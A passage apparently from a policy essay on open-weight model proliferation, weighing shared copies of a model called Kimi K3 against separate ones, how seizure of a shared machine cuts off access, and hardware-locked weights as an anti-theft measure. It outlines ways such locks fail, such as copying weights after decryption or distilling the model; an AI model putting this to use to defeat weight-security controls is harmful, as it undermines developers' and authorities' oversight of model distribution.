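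Sending 1,000 people their own copies of K3 means moving 1,560 TB. If they share a copy running on one machine, only 1.56 TB has to be moved, and each person receives less than half a megabyte of text a day, which a phone can handle. This largely answers the claim that the size of the file limits who can use the model, because a group can split the cost of a machine that few of its members could afford alone. Sharing also makes distribution easier, since one successful transfer may be enough.

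A shared copy is easier to shut down than 1,000 separate ones. If the authorities seize the machine, everyone loses access at once, unless the operator has a backup and somewhere else to run it. Users must also trust the operator, who can read their questions. An operator in a country where the model is legal would have less to fear, which is why MacCarthy's proposal for cooperation with China also matters here.

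### Models tied to particular hardware

A developer could try to make stolen weights useless on the wrong machine by using hardware-specific models. Barnett and colleagues credit this idea to a 2024 paper by Clifford and colleagues.

One simple method would be to encrypt the weights and keep the key inside approved chips. This would protect the file on a drive or in transit, but a thief who copied the weights after decryption would have an ordinary model. A stronger method would make the weights themselves produce wrong or very slow results on other hardware. The whole approach still lacks working prototypes, and according to Barnett and colleagues, researchers have not settled important details.

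Kimi K3 shows how hard a strong lock might be to build. Moonshot trained it for 4-bit storage. B300 chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers directly, but on H100s software has to convert the weights to 16 bits during each calculation. This is one reason 32 H100s gave a single user only 5.8 tokens a second, while eight B300s gave 101. Slow connections between the four H100 machines probably contributed too. K3 still works on H100s, and hobbyists soon had it running on Apple computers, which Moonshot had not designed it for.

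A developer who wanted a lock would have to make that sort of conversion impractical, even for someone who could retrain the model. The lock would also have to be in place before the weights leaked, so it would not affect copies of K3 that people already have. It also would not prevent someone with access to an approved machine from distilling the model into one that runs on ordinary hardware.
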